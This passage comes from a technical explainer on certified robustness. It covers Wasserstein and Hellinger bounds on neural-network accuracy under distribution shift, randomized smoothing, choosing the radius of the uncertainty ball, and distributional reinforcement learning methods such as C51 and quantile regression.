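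One reply is that the number of uncertain inputs matters more than the number of weights. If only one sensor is noisy and everything else is fixed, the inputs lie on a line, and a network divides a line into far fewer pieces than it does a ten-dimensional space. This helps with a controller that has a few sensors, but not with a camera that has noise in every pixel.

Another option is to certify only the small part of the system that makes the decision. Many systems put a small network on top of the embeddings of a large one. Nobody can write down the distribution of those embeddings, but with the cluster bound of Figueiredo and colleagues, samples are enough to limit it in W2 distance. The global rule then multiplies that limit by the small network's L to bound its outputs. A W2 bound of 0.53 on the inputs, as on the MiniBooNE data, becomes 1.06 on the outputs when L = 2. The proof of the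 cluster bound needs only intervals that contain the true probability of each cell, so if an engineer could guarantee such intervals by design, the bound would have no failure probability δ. Either way, the guarantee doesn't cover mistakes in the large model's embeddings.

The most promising approach, at least for new networks, is to design them so that the crude rule is good enough. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, as in the critics with a proven slope, L stays at or below 1 at any depth, and the bound takes almost no computation. But such a network can't map two inputs 0.1 apart to outputs more than 0.1 apart, and some tasks need sharper distinctions.

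None of this helps much with existing language models, because standard attention layers have no global Lipschitz constant unless their inputs are bounded, and there is no formula for the distribution of prompts. For these models, and for networks whose weights are secret, the only bounds available are those computed from samples.

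## Guarantees on performance under distribution shift

A bound on how far a network's outputs can move only indirectly indicates how often the network will be right. People usually want a guarantee of the form "accuracy stays above 70% for every distribution within Wasserstein distance ε of the test data". This includes the distribution an adversary would choose, so nobody has to predict the kind of shift. The guarantee applies to average accuracy, so it doesn't ensure that the network is right on any particular input.

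### The worst distribution in the ball

Let ℓ(z) be a model's loss on an example z, meaning an input together with its label, and let P be the reference distribution. The claim requires an upper bound on the worst-case loss

$$R(\varepsilon)=\sup_{Q:\,W_p(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}E_Q\,\ell(z).$$

Training a model to minimize this quantity is called distributionally robust optimization. The supremum is over infinitely many distributions, but it has a dual with a single unknown number λ. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, credit several groups with versions of it from 2018 onwards. In its usual form it is

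$$R(\varepsilon)=\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\left\{\lambda\varepsilon^p+E_{z\sim P}\Bigl[\sup_{z'}\bigl(\ell(z')-\lambda\,d(z,z')^p\bigr)\Bigr]\right\}.$$

λ can be read as a penalty on an adversary that moves examples. The adversary can move any example z to any other point z′, and its score is the loss at z′ minus λ · d(z, z′)^p.

One half of the proof is short. Take any Q in the ball and pair its examples z′ with examples z from P by the cheapest plan. Then

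$$E\,\ell(z')=E\bigl[\ell(z')-\lambda d(z,z')^p\bigr]+\lambda E\,d(z,z')^p,$$

where the first term is at most the average of the inner supremum and the second is at most λε^p. So every λ gives a valid upper bound, and a bad choice only makes it loose. The harder half of the theorem is that the best λ gives the exact value, under mild conditions.

For example, suppose the loss is the neuron max(0, 4x − 3), inputs range from 0 to 1, and all the data are at x = 0.5, where the loss is zero. The adversary's best option is either to leave a point where it is, for a gain of 0, or to move it to x = 1, for a gain of 1 − 0.5λ. With p = 1, the expression to minimize is λε + max(0, 1 − 0.5λ). For ε up to 0.5, its minimum is 2ε, at λ = 2. At ε = 0.1, the worst-case average loss is therefore 0.2, which the adversary reaches by moving a fifth of the data to x = 1.

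For an L-Lipschitz loss and p = 1, we can simply set λ = L. Moving an example then never pays, the inner supremum is ℓ(z), and the dual becomes

$$R(\varepsilon)\le E_P\,\ell(z)+L\varepsilon.$$

This is the Lipschitz transfer inequality applied to a loss. It also holds for p > 1, because the Wp ball lies inside the W1 ball of the same radius. For the neuron, it gives a bound of 0.4, twice the true value.

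Squared error has no finite Lipschitz constant L, and W1 doesn't control the mean square, so the worst-case loss can be infinite. In *Concave Certificates*, Chu (2026) shows when this happens for linear predictors whose loss is the absolute error to the power α. The worst-case loss over a Wp ball is infinite at every radius if p is below α, and finite otherwise. A guarantee on mean squared error therefore needs p of at least 2, or a limit on the inputs.

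### From smooth losses to accuracy

In 2018 Aman Sinha, Hongseok Namkoong and John Duchi used the dual to certify neural networks. A search for the inner supremum that stops at a lower peak understates it, and the result is no longer an upper bound. They dealt with this by requiring a smooth loss ℓ, meaning one whose gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance. If we penalize squared distance and set λ above β/2, then ℓ(z′) − λ‖z′ − z‖² is strictly concave, and ordinary gradient ascent finds its only peak.

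Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, explain why this method did not scale. It needs a proven β, which is practical to compute only for small networks, and they list MNIST as its largest dataset. A large β also makes the bound useless for a loss between 0 and 1. With β = 1,000, λ must be at least 500, so at a radius of 0.1 the term λε² is at least 5. Guessing a smaller β lowers the bound, but the result is no longer proven.

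Accuracy is even harder to guarantee, because the 0–1 loss (1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one) jumps at the decision boundary. One workaround bounds the cross-entropy, the usual training loss. When a model misclassifies an example, it assigns the true class a probability of at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy on that example is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The error rate is therefore at most the average cross-entropy divided by 0.69. However, a worst-case average cross-entropy of 0.35 guarantees only about 50% accuracy.

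The dual also works directly for the 0–1 loss, but it needs different information. Let r(z) be the distance from an example to the nearest input that the model gets wrong under the same label, with r(z) = 0 if the model is already wrong. For p = 1, the worst error rate in the ball is

$$\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\left\{\lambda\varepsilon+E_P\max\bigl(0,\,1-\lambda r(z)\bigr)\right\}.$$

The adversary first moves the examples closest to an error. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of examples, another 20% are 0.5 away from an error, and the remaining 70% are 2 away.

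| ε | Worst accuracy in the W1 ball | Worst accuracy if no input moves more than ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 70% |

The last column shows the usual test of adversarial robustness, which limits the change to each input separately. This limit defines a W∞ ball, which is much smaller than the W1 ball of the same radius. A model can therefore lose no accuracy on the usual test at ε = 0.25 and still lose more than a quarter of its accuracy to an adversary that only has to keep the average change within 0.25.

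Bai and colleagues found a similar gap in real networks. They tested image classifiers from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist attacks, using a standard attack that limits the change to each image separately and their own attack, which limits only the root mean square change across images. When they measured an image's change by its most altered pixel value (with a budget of 8/255), average accuracy was 57.66% under the standard attack and 45.46% under theirs. When they used Euclidean distance (with a budget of 1/2), it was 75.78% and 61.69%. Their attack with a less suitable loss function left accuracy at 79.00% and 78.69% under the two measures, so a weak attack would have made the networks look safe.

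An attack only shows that accuracy can fall at least as far as it did under that attack. A guarantee requires proven lower bounds on r(z), which take a lot of computation for large networks. Randomizing the input avoids the need for these bounds.

### Randomizing the input

In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) add random noise to every input before passing it to the model, which can be any black box. They certify the accuracy of the randomized model, which makes one noisy prediction per input.

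Let h̄(x, y) be the probability that this model is right on input x with label y. The first step is to bound how fast h̄ can change. If the noise distributions around two inputs overlap heavily, the model receives nearly the same noisy inputs in both cases, so it must be right about equally often. More exactly, the two values of h̄ differ by at most the total variation between the two noise distributions. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every coordinate, and inputs a Euclidean distance t apart, this is

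$$\psi(t)=\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{t}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)=2\Phi\!\left(\frac{t}{2\sigma}\right)-1,$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable.

The second step goes from pairs of inputs to distributions. Pair the original examples with the shifted ones by a plan whose average distance is at most ε. Kumar and colleagues set the distance between examples with different labels to infinity, so a plan with a finite average never changes a label. The accuracy then changes by at most the average of ψ(d) over the pairs. Because ψ is concave, this average is at most ψ of the average distance, and therefore

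$$\left|E_P\,\bar h-E_Q\,\bar h\right|\le\psi(\varepsilon).$$

For σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, the bound is 2Φ(0.25) − 1 = 0.197, so accuracy falls by at most about 20 percentage points. Because the bound is concave, an adversary can't exceed it by spreading the budget unevenly. For example, moving half the inputs by 0.5 and leaving the rest alone gives ½ × 0.383 = 0.191, which is slightly less.

The proof needs no Lipschitz constant for the network because the noise makes h̄ Lipschitz for any network. Its Lipschitz constant is at most the steepest slope of ψ, 1/(σ√(2π)), which is 0.80 for σ = 0.5. A straight line with this slope gives 0.1995 at ε = 0.25, close to the value of ψ. At ε = 1.25 the line gives 1, which is useless as a bound, while ψ gives 0.79.

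Having to work on noisy inputs makes the model less accurate on the original data. A CIFAR-10 photograph is 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. A Euclidean distance of 0.25, spread evenly, changes each number by 0.0045, slightly more than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Protecting against that change with σ = 0.5 requires noise whose standard deviation is half the entire range. More noise would allow a larger radius but would hide more of the picture.

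### Color, hue and brightness

The method is more useful when the ground metric suits the shift. Halving the green in a picture whose green values are all 0.5 moves it by 8 in Euclidean distance, far outside any useful ball, although a person would still recognize everything in it. Kumar and colleagues therefore describe a color shift by a vector of three exponents of 2, one for each color channel. The vector (1, −1, 0) doubles the red, halves the green and leaves the blue unchanged, and they then rescale the picture so that its maximum value is 1. The distance between two pictures is the length of the vector that turns one into the other, or infinite if no such vector exists. With this metric, the method adds noise by recoloring pictures at random.

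They trained a ResNet-110, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. In one comparison they used recoloring noise with σ = 10, which is large enough that the formula for ψ limits the loss of accuracy from doubling the red and halving the green in every picture to 5.6 points. They report that the certified accuracy for small shifts often exceeded an ordinary model's measured accuracy on randomly shifted pictures. For brightness and saturation they used uniform noise of width a, which gives a simpler bound of ε/a. Computing a certificate from 100,000 samples at 99.9% confidence took about 25 seconds.

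Rotating every picture's hue by a random angle, uniform over the whole circle, gives a picture and a hue-shifted copy of it exactly the same distribution of noisy pictures, so ψ is zero and the guarantee doesn't weaken with distance. The certified accuracy was 87.9% for hue shifts of any size. Similarly, keeping one randomly chosen color channel and discarding the other two gave a certified accuracy of 87.1% for color shifts of any size.

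These are the strongest results in the paper because they don't require knowing the radius. They hold because the model can no longer use the information that the shift changes. But they cover only shifts of exactly the stated kind. If a new camera recolors the pictures and also blurs them, the distance is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. Strictly speaking, even rounding the recolored values to whole numbers takes a picture outside the family.

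### Attacks that move brightness within one image

Some research on adversarial attacks uses "Wasserstein ball" for a different object. It treats a single image as a distribution of brightness across its pixels and measures how far the brightness has to move to produce the altered image. Moving a white dot by one pixel on a black background gives a Wasserstein distance of 1 and moving it by 20 pixels gives 20, while the Euclidean distance is √2 in both cases. The Wasserstein distance therefore suits small translations and distortions.

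A defense against such attacks guarantees that the model's answer for one image stays the same, while a certificate for a ball of data distributions bounds an average over all images, whichever distance is used to compare images. Kumar and colleagues make the same distinction between their work and these attacks. The two ideas can be combined by using the brightness-moving distance between images as the ground metric between datasets. A radius of 0.1 would mean different things for images and for datasets, so a certificate has to state which distance it uses.

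### First-order estimates

A much faster approach is to extrapolate from the slope of the loss at the data. For p above 1, Bai and colleagues use the expansion

$$R(\varepsilon)=E_P\,\ell+\varepsilon\,\bigl(E_P\|\nabla\ell\|_*^q\bigr)^{1/q}+o(\varepsilon),\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1,$$

where ‖·‖* is the norm dual to the one that measures changes to the input. From this they derive estimates of the worst-case accuracy. For a batch of 100 images these took between 0.17 and 1.46 seconds, compared with between 175 and 2,369 seconds for the standard attack.

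Bai and colleagues call the results certified bounds, but the o(ε) term is an error of unknown size that becomes negligible only as the radius goes to zero. For example, the neuron's slope is zero at x = 0.5, so the formula predicts no increase in loss. But an adversary limited to a W2 ball of radius 0.25 can move a quarter of the data to x = 1 and raise the average loss to 0.25.

Bai and colleagues' own experiments show the same failure. At a budget of 8/255, the supposed lower bound on accuracy was invalid for some networks because it was higher than their accuracy under an actual attack. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold for small attacks and that people might apply them to larger ones. The estimates are useful for comparing many networks quickly, but they don't guarantee the performance of any of them.

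### Concave certificates

Chu proves a tighter bound than Lε. Suppose Δ(t) is the largest increase in loss from moving any one data point a distance of at most t, and C is the lowest concave curve lying above Δ. For p = 1, the worst-case loss exceeds the average loss by at most C(ε). The proof uses concavity in the same way as Kumar's.

For the neuron, Δ(t) is zero up to t = 0.25 and then rises to 1 at t = 0.5. The lowest concave curve above it is the line 2t, so the bound at ε = 0.1 is 0.2. This equals the true value and is half the Lipschitz bound. The new bound also applies to discontinuous losses, including the 0–1 loss.

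The certificate can be too weak because it treats every example as if it were the most fragile one. In the model with three groups of examples, Δ jumps from 0 to 1 at a distance of 0.5, and at ε = 0.25 the certificate guarantees an accuracy of only 40%. A companion result, which averages over the examples, shows that the worst-case accuracy is at most 71.25%. The true value is 62.5%. For real data, a single correctly classified example very close to the decision boundary makes the guarantee worthless.

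Computing Δ exactly for a deep network is usually intractable, so Chu builds an upper bound layer by layer from concave curves. For the normalization step in a modern network, with n numbers and a small constant c, the curve is

$$F(t)=\frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2/(4n)+c}}.$$

With n = 768 and c = 0.00001, F(1) is 55, which improves on the Lipschitz bound of 316. But for any inputs, two outputs of this step are at most 2√n ≈ 55.4 apart, so at t = 1 the curve is already close to that limit.

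Chu also proposes the method for bounding how well very large networks generalize, because the resulting bounds contain no explicit factor for width or depth. For GPT-3, a traditional bound with a billion samples contains an uninformative term of about 365. Chu's bound instead uses a radius that must be at least the distance between the sample and the true distribution, and this distance shrinks like N^(−1/n). With N = 10⁹ and n = 12,288, that factor is 0.998, so a billion samples barely reduce the radius.

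### Certificates in Hellinger distance

Weber and colleagues give up the Wasserstein ball and use the Hellinger distance, scaled so that its largest value is 1 instead of √2. If a model has error rate e_P on the reference distribution, their bound for every Q within Hellinger distance ρ is equivalent to

$$\sqrt{e_Q}\;\le\;(1-\rho^2)\sqrt{e_P}+\sqrt{\rho^2(2-\rho^2)}\,\sqrt{1-e_P},$$

provided that ρ² is at most 1 − √e_P.

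The formula has a geometric explanation. The square roots of the probabilities of all possible examples form a vector of length 1, because their squares add up to one. The error rate is the squared length of the part of this vector that belongs to misclassified examples. The Hellinger distance fixes the angle between the vectors for P and Q, and a small angle limits how much longer that part can be under Q. If the error rate under P is 10% and ρ = 0.1, the error rate under Q is at most 20%.

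The only information the certificate needs about the model is its results on a sample, so it works for networks of any size. Weber and colleagues computed it with 99% confidence for a large ImageNet classifier and for language models such as BERT, and they describe these as the first useful certificates at that scale.

In one test, the digits 0–4 were colored green and 5–9 red, a classifier was trained on them, and digits with the colors swapped were then mixed in. The classifier had learned the colors, so it failed on the swapped digits. Replacing 10% of the data with swapped digits gives a Hellinger distance of 0.227. For a classifier that makes no errors on the original colors, the formula gives an upper bound of exactly 10% on the error rate, which is the rate if it gets every swapped digit wrong.

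However, if no JPEG picture is identical to any uncompressed one, the two distributions don't overlap, so ρ is 1 and the certificate guarantees nothing about performance on compressed pictures. Weber and colleagues found that their bound was much tighter than two Wasserstein certificates when they moved a mixture of Gaussian clusters, but this comparison depends on the width of the clusters. Moving a Gaussian by 0.25 gives a W1 of 0.25 whatever its width, but the Hellinger distance is 0.088 if the standard deviation is 1 and indistinguishable from 1 if the standard deviation is 0.01.

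The Hellinger certificate suits shifts where familiar examples become more or less common, and the Wasserstein certificate suits those where the examples themselves change. Kumar's noise connects the two certificates by creating overlap between distributions that previously had none.

### Fairness and small groups

A developer may want to certify that a model stays about equally accurate for two groups of people. A guarantee on overall accuracy isn't enough, because an adversary can concentrate all of the allowed shift on one group. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the data and examples can't change groups. An average shift of 0.25 over everyone then allows an average shift of 2.5 within that group. With σ = 0.5, Kumar's bound on the fall in the group's accuracy is 0.988, which guarantees almost nothing for that group.

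Giving each group its own Wasserstein ball solves this problem. If each group's distribution shifts by at most 0.25, its accuracy changes by at most 0.197, and the accuracy gap between the groups can grow by at most 0.394. This requires a proven radius for the smaller group alone and enough data from that group to measure its accuracy.

### How large the radius should be

In distributionally robust training, the radius of the Wasserstein ball often has to cover both the error from having a finite sample and any later shift. If the ball has to contain the true distribution, the sampling error alone requires a radius of order n^(−1/d) for n samples in d dimensions, which shrinks too slowly to be useful for images.

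Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, show that the worst-case loss over the ball only has to be at least the true loss for every model under consideration, even if the ball doesn't contain the true distribution. Sampling error in an average loss is of order 1/√n, and widening the ball by ρ raises the worst-case loss by roughly ρ times the typical slope of the loss. A radius of order 1/√n therefore suffices in any dimension d. For n = 10,000 and d = 20, 1/√n is 0.01, while n^(−1/d), the order of the radius needed to contain the true distribution, is 0.63.

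If the radius ρ is larger than the ρ_n needed to cover sampling error, the guarantee also holds for every distribution Q with W2(P, Q)² ≤ ρ(ρ − ρ_n). For ρ = 0.2 and ρ_n = 0.05, this allows a W2 shift of up to 0.173. The radius also has an upper limit, which Azizian and colleagues call the critical radius. Beyond it, for at least one model, an adversary can move all the data to where the loss is highest, so the worst-case loss equals the maximum loss and no longer depends on the data.

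The theorem assumes that the data lie in a bounded convex set and that the losses are twice differentiable, with slopes that don't vanish on average. These assumptions exclude 0–1 accuracy and, strictly, networks with ReLU activations. The 1/√n radius also contains constants whose values aren't stated, so the theorem shows that a good radius exists but doesn't give its value.

Sampling error is simpler to handle when the model is already trained. Kumar and colleagues measure accuracy on fresh examples and take a Clopper–Pearson lower limit, as in the cluster bound of Figueiredo and colleagues, so the radius only has to cover the shift.

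### Is the real shift inside the ball?

All these theorems have the form "if the shift is at most ε, then accuracy stays above a". The biggest weakness of the approach is that a company can use the conclusion only if it can show that the shift is at most ε in the theorem's ground metric.

Suppose a monitor estimates that W1 is 0.2 when the true distance is 0.6. With σ = 0.5, the company would promise that accuracy falls by at most 16 points, but a shift of 0.6 allows a fall of up to 45 points. The theorem is correct, but the company has put an unproven number into it, so the result is also an estimate. Errors of this size are realistic, since the critics that Korotin and colleagues tested were sometimes wrong by a factor of three.

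A high-confidence upper bound computed from samples can replace the estimate, but it is usually too large to be useful in high dimensions. For example, the bound is 0.80 for 10,000 unpaired points in the 20-dimensional cube, which would allow performance to fall by 58 points. The bound can be small enough when the data consist of a few well-chosen measurements or form tight clusters.

Paired samples are much better because the estimation error does not depend on the dimension. Suppose the shift comes from a new compression format, and the company can compress 10,000 old pictures and measure how far each one moves. The average distance estimates the expected distance under a real coupling, which W1 cannot exceed. If the average is 0.20 and no picture can move by more than 2, Hoeffding's inequality adds 2 × √(ln 20/20,000) = 0.024. With 95% confidence, W1 is at most 0.224, so accuracy falls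 by at most 18 points. If the measurement of the original accuracy has a 0.1% chance of failure, the combined guarantee fails with probability at most 5.1%.

Sometimes the radius is known by design. Kumar and colleagues consider a camera that makes its photographs "unlearnable" by adding a small disturbance, so that a model trained on them fails on clean photographs. If the camera never changes a photograph by more than ε, then W1 between the clean and disturbed photographs is at most ε. The certificate then gives a lower bound on accuracy on clean photographs, based on accuracy on disturbed ones. In their experiment, ordinary training gave high accuracy on disturbed photographs and low accuracy on clean ones. With noise, the two accuracies were similar, but substantially lower overall.

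### Labels that change

No amount of unlabelled data can establish that similar inputs still have the same labels. Suppose half of all messages contain a certain phrase, and at first all of these are spam and none of the others are. A year later the reverse is true. The distribution of messages has not changed, so the Wasserstein distance between the inputs is zero, but a filter that was perfect at first now misclassifies every message. Anyone who monitors only the inputs therefore has to assume that similar inputs still have the same labels.

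Kumar sets the distance between examples with different labels to infinity, so the distance between two distributions is finite only if every class has the same share in both. If spam goes from 50% of messages to 51%, the distance is infinite and the certificate no longer applies. One repair is to split the shift into two steps. If changing 1% of the examples is enough to account for the new mix of labels, and the rest of the shift is within ε, accuracy falls by at most 0.01 + ψ(ε). Chu instead makes the distance between examples with different labels finite, so the adversary has to divide its budget between inputs and labels. Both approaches require labelled examples from the new distribution, or a reason to believe that few labels have changed.

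The Hellinger certificate is easy to apply when the mix of classes changes but each class looks the same as before, because the distance can then be calculated from the class frequencies. For other shifts, Weber and colleagues describe estimating the Hellinger distance from unlabelled data as largely an open problem.

With enough labelled data from the new distribution, the company can measure the new accuracy directly and has little need for a certificate. If accuracy is 85% on 10,000 independent labelled examples, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true accuracy above 83.7% with 95% confidence, without requiring a ground metric or radius. A Wasserstein certificate is most useful when labels are expensive or the new distribution doesn't exist yet.

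### Data from the future

In the second case there are no samples to collect, and the company can't get the radius from today's data. The radius could instead come from software that rejects inputs too far from an approved original, or from a contract that fixes the compression format. Otherwise the radius is an assumption, and the company should say so.

The assumption can still be useful if the company works backwards from the accuracy it needs. Suppose a randomized model with σ = 0.5 has a proven accuracy of 85% today and the application needs 75%. Solving ψ(ε) = 0.10 gives ε = 0.126. The engineers can then check whether anything planned or foreseeable could move the inputs by more than 0.126 on average. If a planned camera upgrade moves the inputs by 8, the certificate won't cover it, and the engineers know before the upgrade that they need new labelled tests.

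## Reward and return distributions

Rewards are single numbers, so the W1 distance between two reward distributions is the area between their cumulative distribution functions. This makes them much easier to compare than distributions of photographs or embeddings, and ten thousand independent episodes are often enough to give useful upper and lower bounds on W1.

### A margin of error you can compute

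Suppose every reward lies between a and b. Write F for the true cumulative distribution function and F̂ for that of n independent observed rewards. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, with the constant that Pascal Massart proved in 1990, is

$$\Pr\Bigl(\sup_x|\hat F(x)-F(x)|>t\Bigr)\le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

It holds for every distribution, and the same t covers the whole curve at once. If two curves are never more than t apart, the area between them is at most (b − a)t, so W1 between the sample and its distribution is at most (b − a)t. We can do this for P and for Q, allowing each a failure probability of δ/2. The triangle inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

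$$\bigl|W_1(P,Q)-W_1(\hat P_n,\hat Q_n)\bigr|\;\le\;2(b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 rewards on each side and 95% confidence, the plug-in estimate is within 0.03(b − a) of the true distance. With 100 on each side, the margin is ten times wider. For an upper bound alone, the Hoeffding correction from the section on samples is smaller, at 0.017(b − a) for 10,000 rewards on each side. But the DKW margin also gives a lower bound, and it doesn't require choosing a test function in advance.

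The margin can be too wide to detect rare disasters. The delivery robot's rewards range from −10 to 0.8, so after 10,000 trips under each controller the margin is 0.03 × 10.8 = 0.32. The true distance between P and Q is only 0.108, so the tester couldn't prove that the new controller is different. The margin is this wide because DKW allows for an error of about 0.015 everywhere on the curve, while the observed share of crashes has a standard deviation of only 0.001. Counting crashes gives a much tighter bound. If the old controller always earns 0.8, every trip under the new one earns either 0.8 or −10, and 100 of 10,000 trips end in a crash, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the crash rate is about 0.81% to 1.21%. That puts W1 between 0.088 and 0.131.

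Returns have a wider range than single rewards. If each reward is between 0 and 1 and the agent discounts rewards by a factor of γ = 0.99 per step, the return can be anything from 0 to 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The margin for 10,000 episodes is then 3, and reducing it to 0.3 takes a million episodes. Cutting off endless episodes adds much less error. Rewards after step 1,000 add at most 0.99^1000 × 100 ≈ 0.004 to a return, so stopping there moves each return distribution by no more than that.

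### When the margin fails

Like the other bounds from samples, this margin holds only if the range is known and the draws are independent. A tester can impose a range by clipping rewards at −10 before computing the distance, but the guarantee then covers only the clipped rewards.

Whole episodes can also depend on each other. If 100 simulators start from the same random seed, they all play the same episodes, so the log has far fewer independent episodes than entries. An agent that keeps its memory between episodes also makes them dependent, though less obviously.

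An agent that learns while the tester collects data is another exception. Suppose the robot never crashes in its first 5,000 trips, then changes its policy (its rule for choosing actions) and crashes on 2% of the next 5,000. Over the whole log, the crash rate is 1% and the distance from P is 0.108, but the policy the company is about to deploy is at a distance of 0.216. To get a valid bound, the tester has to freeze the policy and collect new episodes.

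The formula applies only to a single reward. Suppose a robot earns separate scores for speed and safety. One controller gives (0, 0) or (1, 1) with equal probability, and another gives (0, 1) or (1, 0) with equal probability. Each score on its own has the same distribution under both controllers, so both one-dimensional distances are zero, but W1 between the distributions of pairs is 1. If the company can fix weights for speed and safety, the weighted sum is a single number and the margin applies again. Otherwise it needs the bounds for higher dimensions.

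### Learning a return distribution

An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent estimates the average return of each action. A distributional one estimates the whole distribution of returns, which should allow it to tell a safe action from a gamble with the same average. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, made this approach popular. It starts from the observation that the return Z from taking action a in state x is the immediate reward plus the discounted return from whatever comes next:

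$$Z(x,a)\overset{D}{=}R(x,a)+\gamma Z(X',A').$$

The D means that both sides have the same distribution. If the agent has only a guess at these distributions, it can substitute the guess into the right-hand side to get a new one. This step is the distributional Bellman operator, T. It takes the guessed distribution for each possible next state and action, shrinks it by γ, shifts it by the reward, and mixes the results in proportion to their probabilities.

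For a fixed policy, each application of T brings any two guesses closer together. To see this, take two guesses and couple them by giving both the same reward, next state and next action, and pairing their later returns by the cheapest plan. The rewards cancel, and the remaining gap shrinks by a factor of γ. So

$$\overline W_p(TZ_1,TZ_2)\le\gamma\,\overline W_p(Z_1,Z_2),$$

where the bar means the largest distance over all states and actions. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a similar coupling proof. Repeating the step therefore leads to the true return distributions from any starting guess. With γ = 0.9, 44 repetitions cut the error to a hundredth.

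Whether an update brings two return distributions closer together depends on the distance used. Suppose one estimate puts all its probability on a return of 0 and another on a return of 1. After an update with a known reward, the Wasserstein distance between them falls from 1 to γ, but total variation is still 1 and KL divergence is still infinite. The Cramér distance also shrinks, but more slowly. *Statistical Efficiency of Distributional Temporal Difference Learning and Freedman's Inequality* (2024) gives its factor as √γ when the distance is defined as the square root of the integrated squared difference between the cumulative distribution functions.

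The contraction also leads to a certified bound. By the triangle inequality, the distance from a guess Z to the true return Z^π is at most the distance from Z to TZ plus γ times the distance from Z to Z^π. Rearranging gives

$$\overline W_p(Z,Z^\pi)\;\le\;\frac{\overline W_p(Z,TZ)}{1-\gamma}.$$

If one more update would change no distribution by more than 0.02 and γ = 0.99, every learned distribution is within 2 of the true one. But computing the update TZ exactly requires the true probabilities of every reward and next state, and the 0.02 limit must hold for every state, including those the agent never visits. These requirements are realistic for a small, fully specified problem but not for a video game.

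The argument also fails when the agent improves its policy as it learns. Bellemare and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first always returns 0, and the second returns ε + 1 or ε − 1 with equal probability, so the second is slightly better on average. Suppose the agent's guess for the second action is too low by 2ε. It then prefers the first action and predicts a return of exactly 0 in the state before the choice, which is a distance of 1 from the correct distribution. With ε = 0.01 and no discounting, one update turns an error of 0.02 into an error of 1. The average return still converges, but when two actions are tied, the predicted distribution can alternate between two answers forever.

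### Grids and quantiles

Practical algorithms train the network with a loss other than the Wasserstein distance between its prediction and the updated one. The agent sees only one sampled transition at a time, and minimizing the Wasserstein distance to samples can lead to the wrong distribution. Bellemare and colleagues used a coin example of this problem to argue for the Cramér distance.

C51, the algorithm from the 2017 paper, learns the probabilities of 51 fixed return values, spaced 0.4 apart from −10 to 10. An update moves the values off this grid, so C51 splits each one's probability between the two nearest grid values and trains the network with a KL loss. Bellemare and colleagues report a mean score of 701% of human performance on 57 Atari games, compared with 228% for DQN, the standard agent that predicts only the average return.

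A good score doesn't show that the distributions are right. Any return below −10 counts as −10, so a loss of 1,000 would look like a loss of 10. The splitting also adds a variance of up to 0.04 at each update, and with γ = 0.99 these additions can build up to a standard deviation of 1.4 even if the game has no randomness. Bellemare and colleagues noticed that their learned distributions were often close to Gaussian although the games were deterministic, and suspected that the grid was the cause.

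Quantile methods do the reverse and fix the probabilities while learning the values. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017) introduced the best-known one, QR-DQN. The network predicts m values, each with probability 1/m, which should settle at the middle of each of m equal slices of the distribution. If a sampled target is above the value for level τ, the value moves up by a step proportional to τ. If the target is below, it moves down by a step proportional to 1 − τ. The steps balance when a fraction τ of the targets is below. These are also the m equally weighted values with the smallest possible W1 distance to the true distribution, and the agent can learn them from single samples. (A later method, IQN, lets the network take any level τ as an input instead of using a fixed list.)

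A short list of quantiles can still miss a rare crash. With 32 quantiles, the lowest is at the 1.6% level. Under Q the robot crashes on 1% of trips, so all 32 values are 0.8 even when they are correct, and the list doesn't show the crash. With 60 quantiles, one value is −10, which makes the crash rate look like 1.7% because each value represents 1/60 of trips.

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* that after T updates with suitable step sizes, the W∞ error is of order √(m/T), up to logarithmic factors, where m is the number of quantiles. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes about 100 times as many updates, and doubling the number of quantiles takes about twice as many for the same accuracy. This rate holds partly because extreme quantiles, which are pulled only weakly towards their targets, also receive less noise.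 A W∞ guarantee is unusually strong because it limits the error in the worst 1% of returns by the same amount as in any other part of the distribution.

Cheng and colleagues' guarantee covers only a table with a separate entry for each state, not a neural network. It assumes a fixed policy and a fresh transition from every state at each update. It bounds the distance to the best answer the update can reach with m quantiles, which differs from the true return distribution when m is small. Rewards must also have smooth densities, which excludes the delivery robot. That assumption is hard to avoid with W∞, because estimating a 1% crash rate as 1.1% gives a W∞ error of 10.8. The bound also contains a constant that depends on the environment, which users usually can't calculate. The simulations match the predicted rates, but they use a single state and seven quantiles.

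### Checking learned risks against replayed games

None of these theorems covers the agents people train in practice, which use neural networks and changing policies. Prasad (2026) tested such agents in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, using 33 training runs of QR-DQN, C51 and IQN on three games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. At each chosen moment, Prasad saved the game state, restarted from it up to 2,000 times for each of the agent's two best actions, and compared the actual returns with the predicted ones.

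The test measured the excess Wasserstein gap, the amount by which W1 between two actions exceeds the difference in their average returns. The gap is zero when one action is at least as good as the other at every quantile, as with P over Q. It is positive when each action is better at some quantiles. Q and R have the same average return, 0.692, so their excess gap equals the W1 between them, 0.214. A cautious agent would prefer R, and an agent that looks only at averages would be indifferent.

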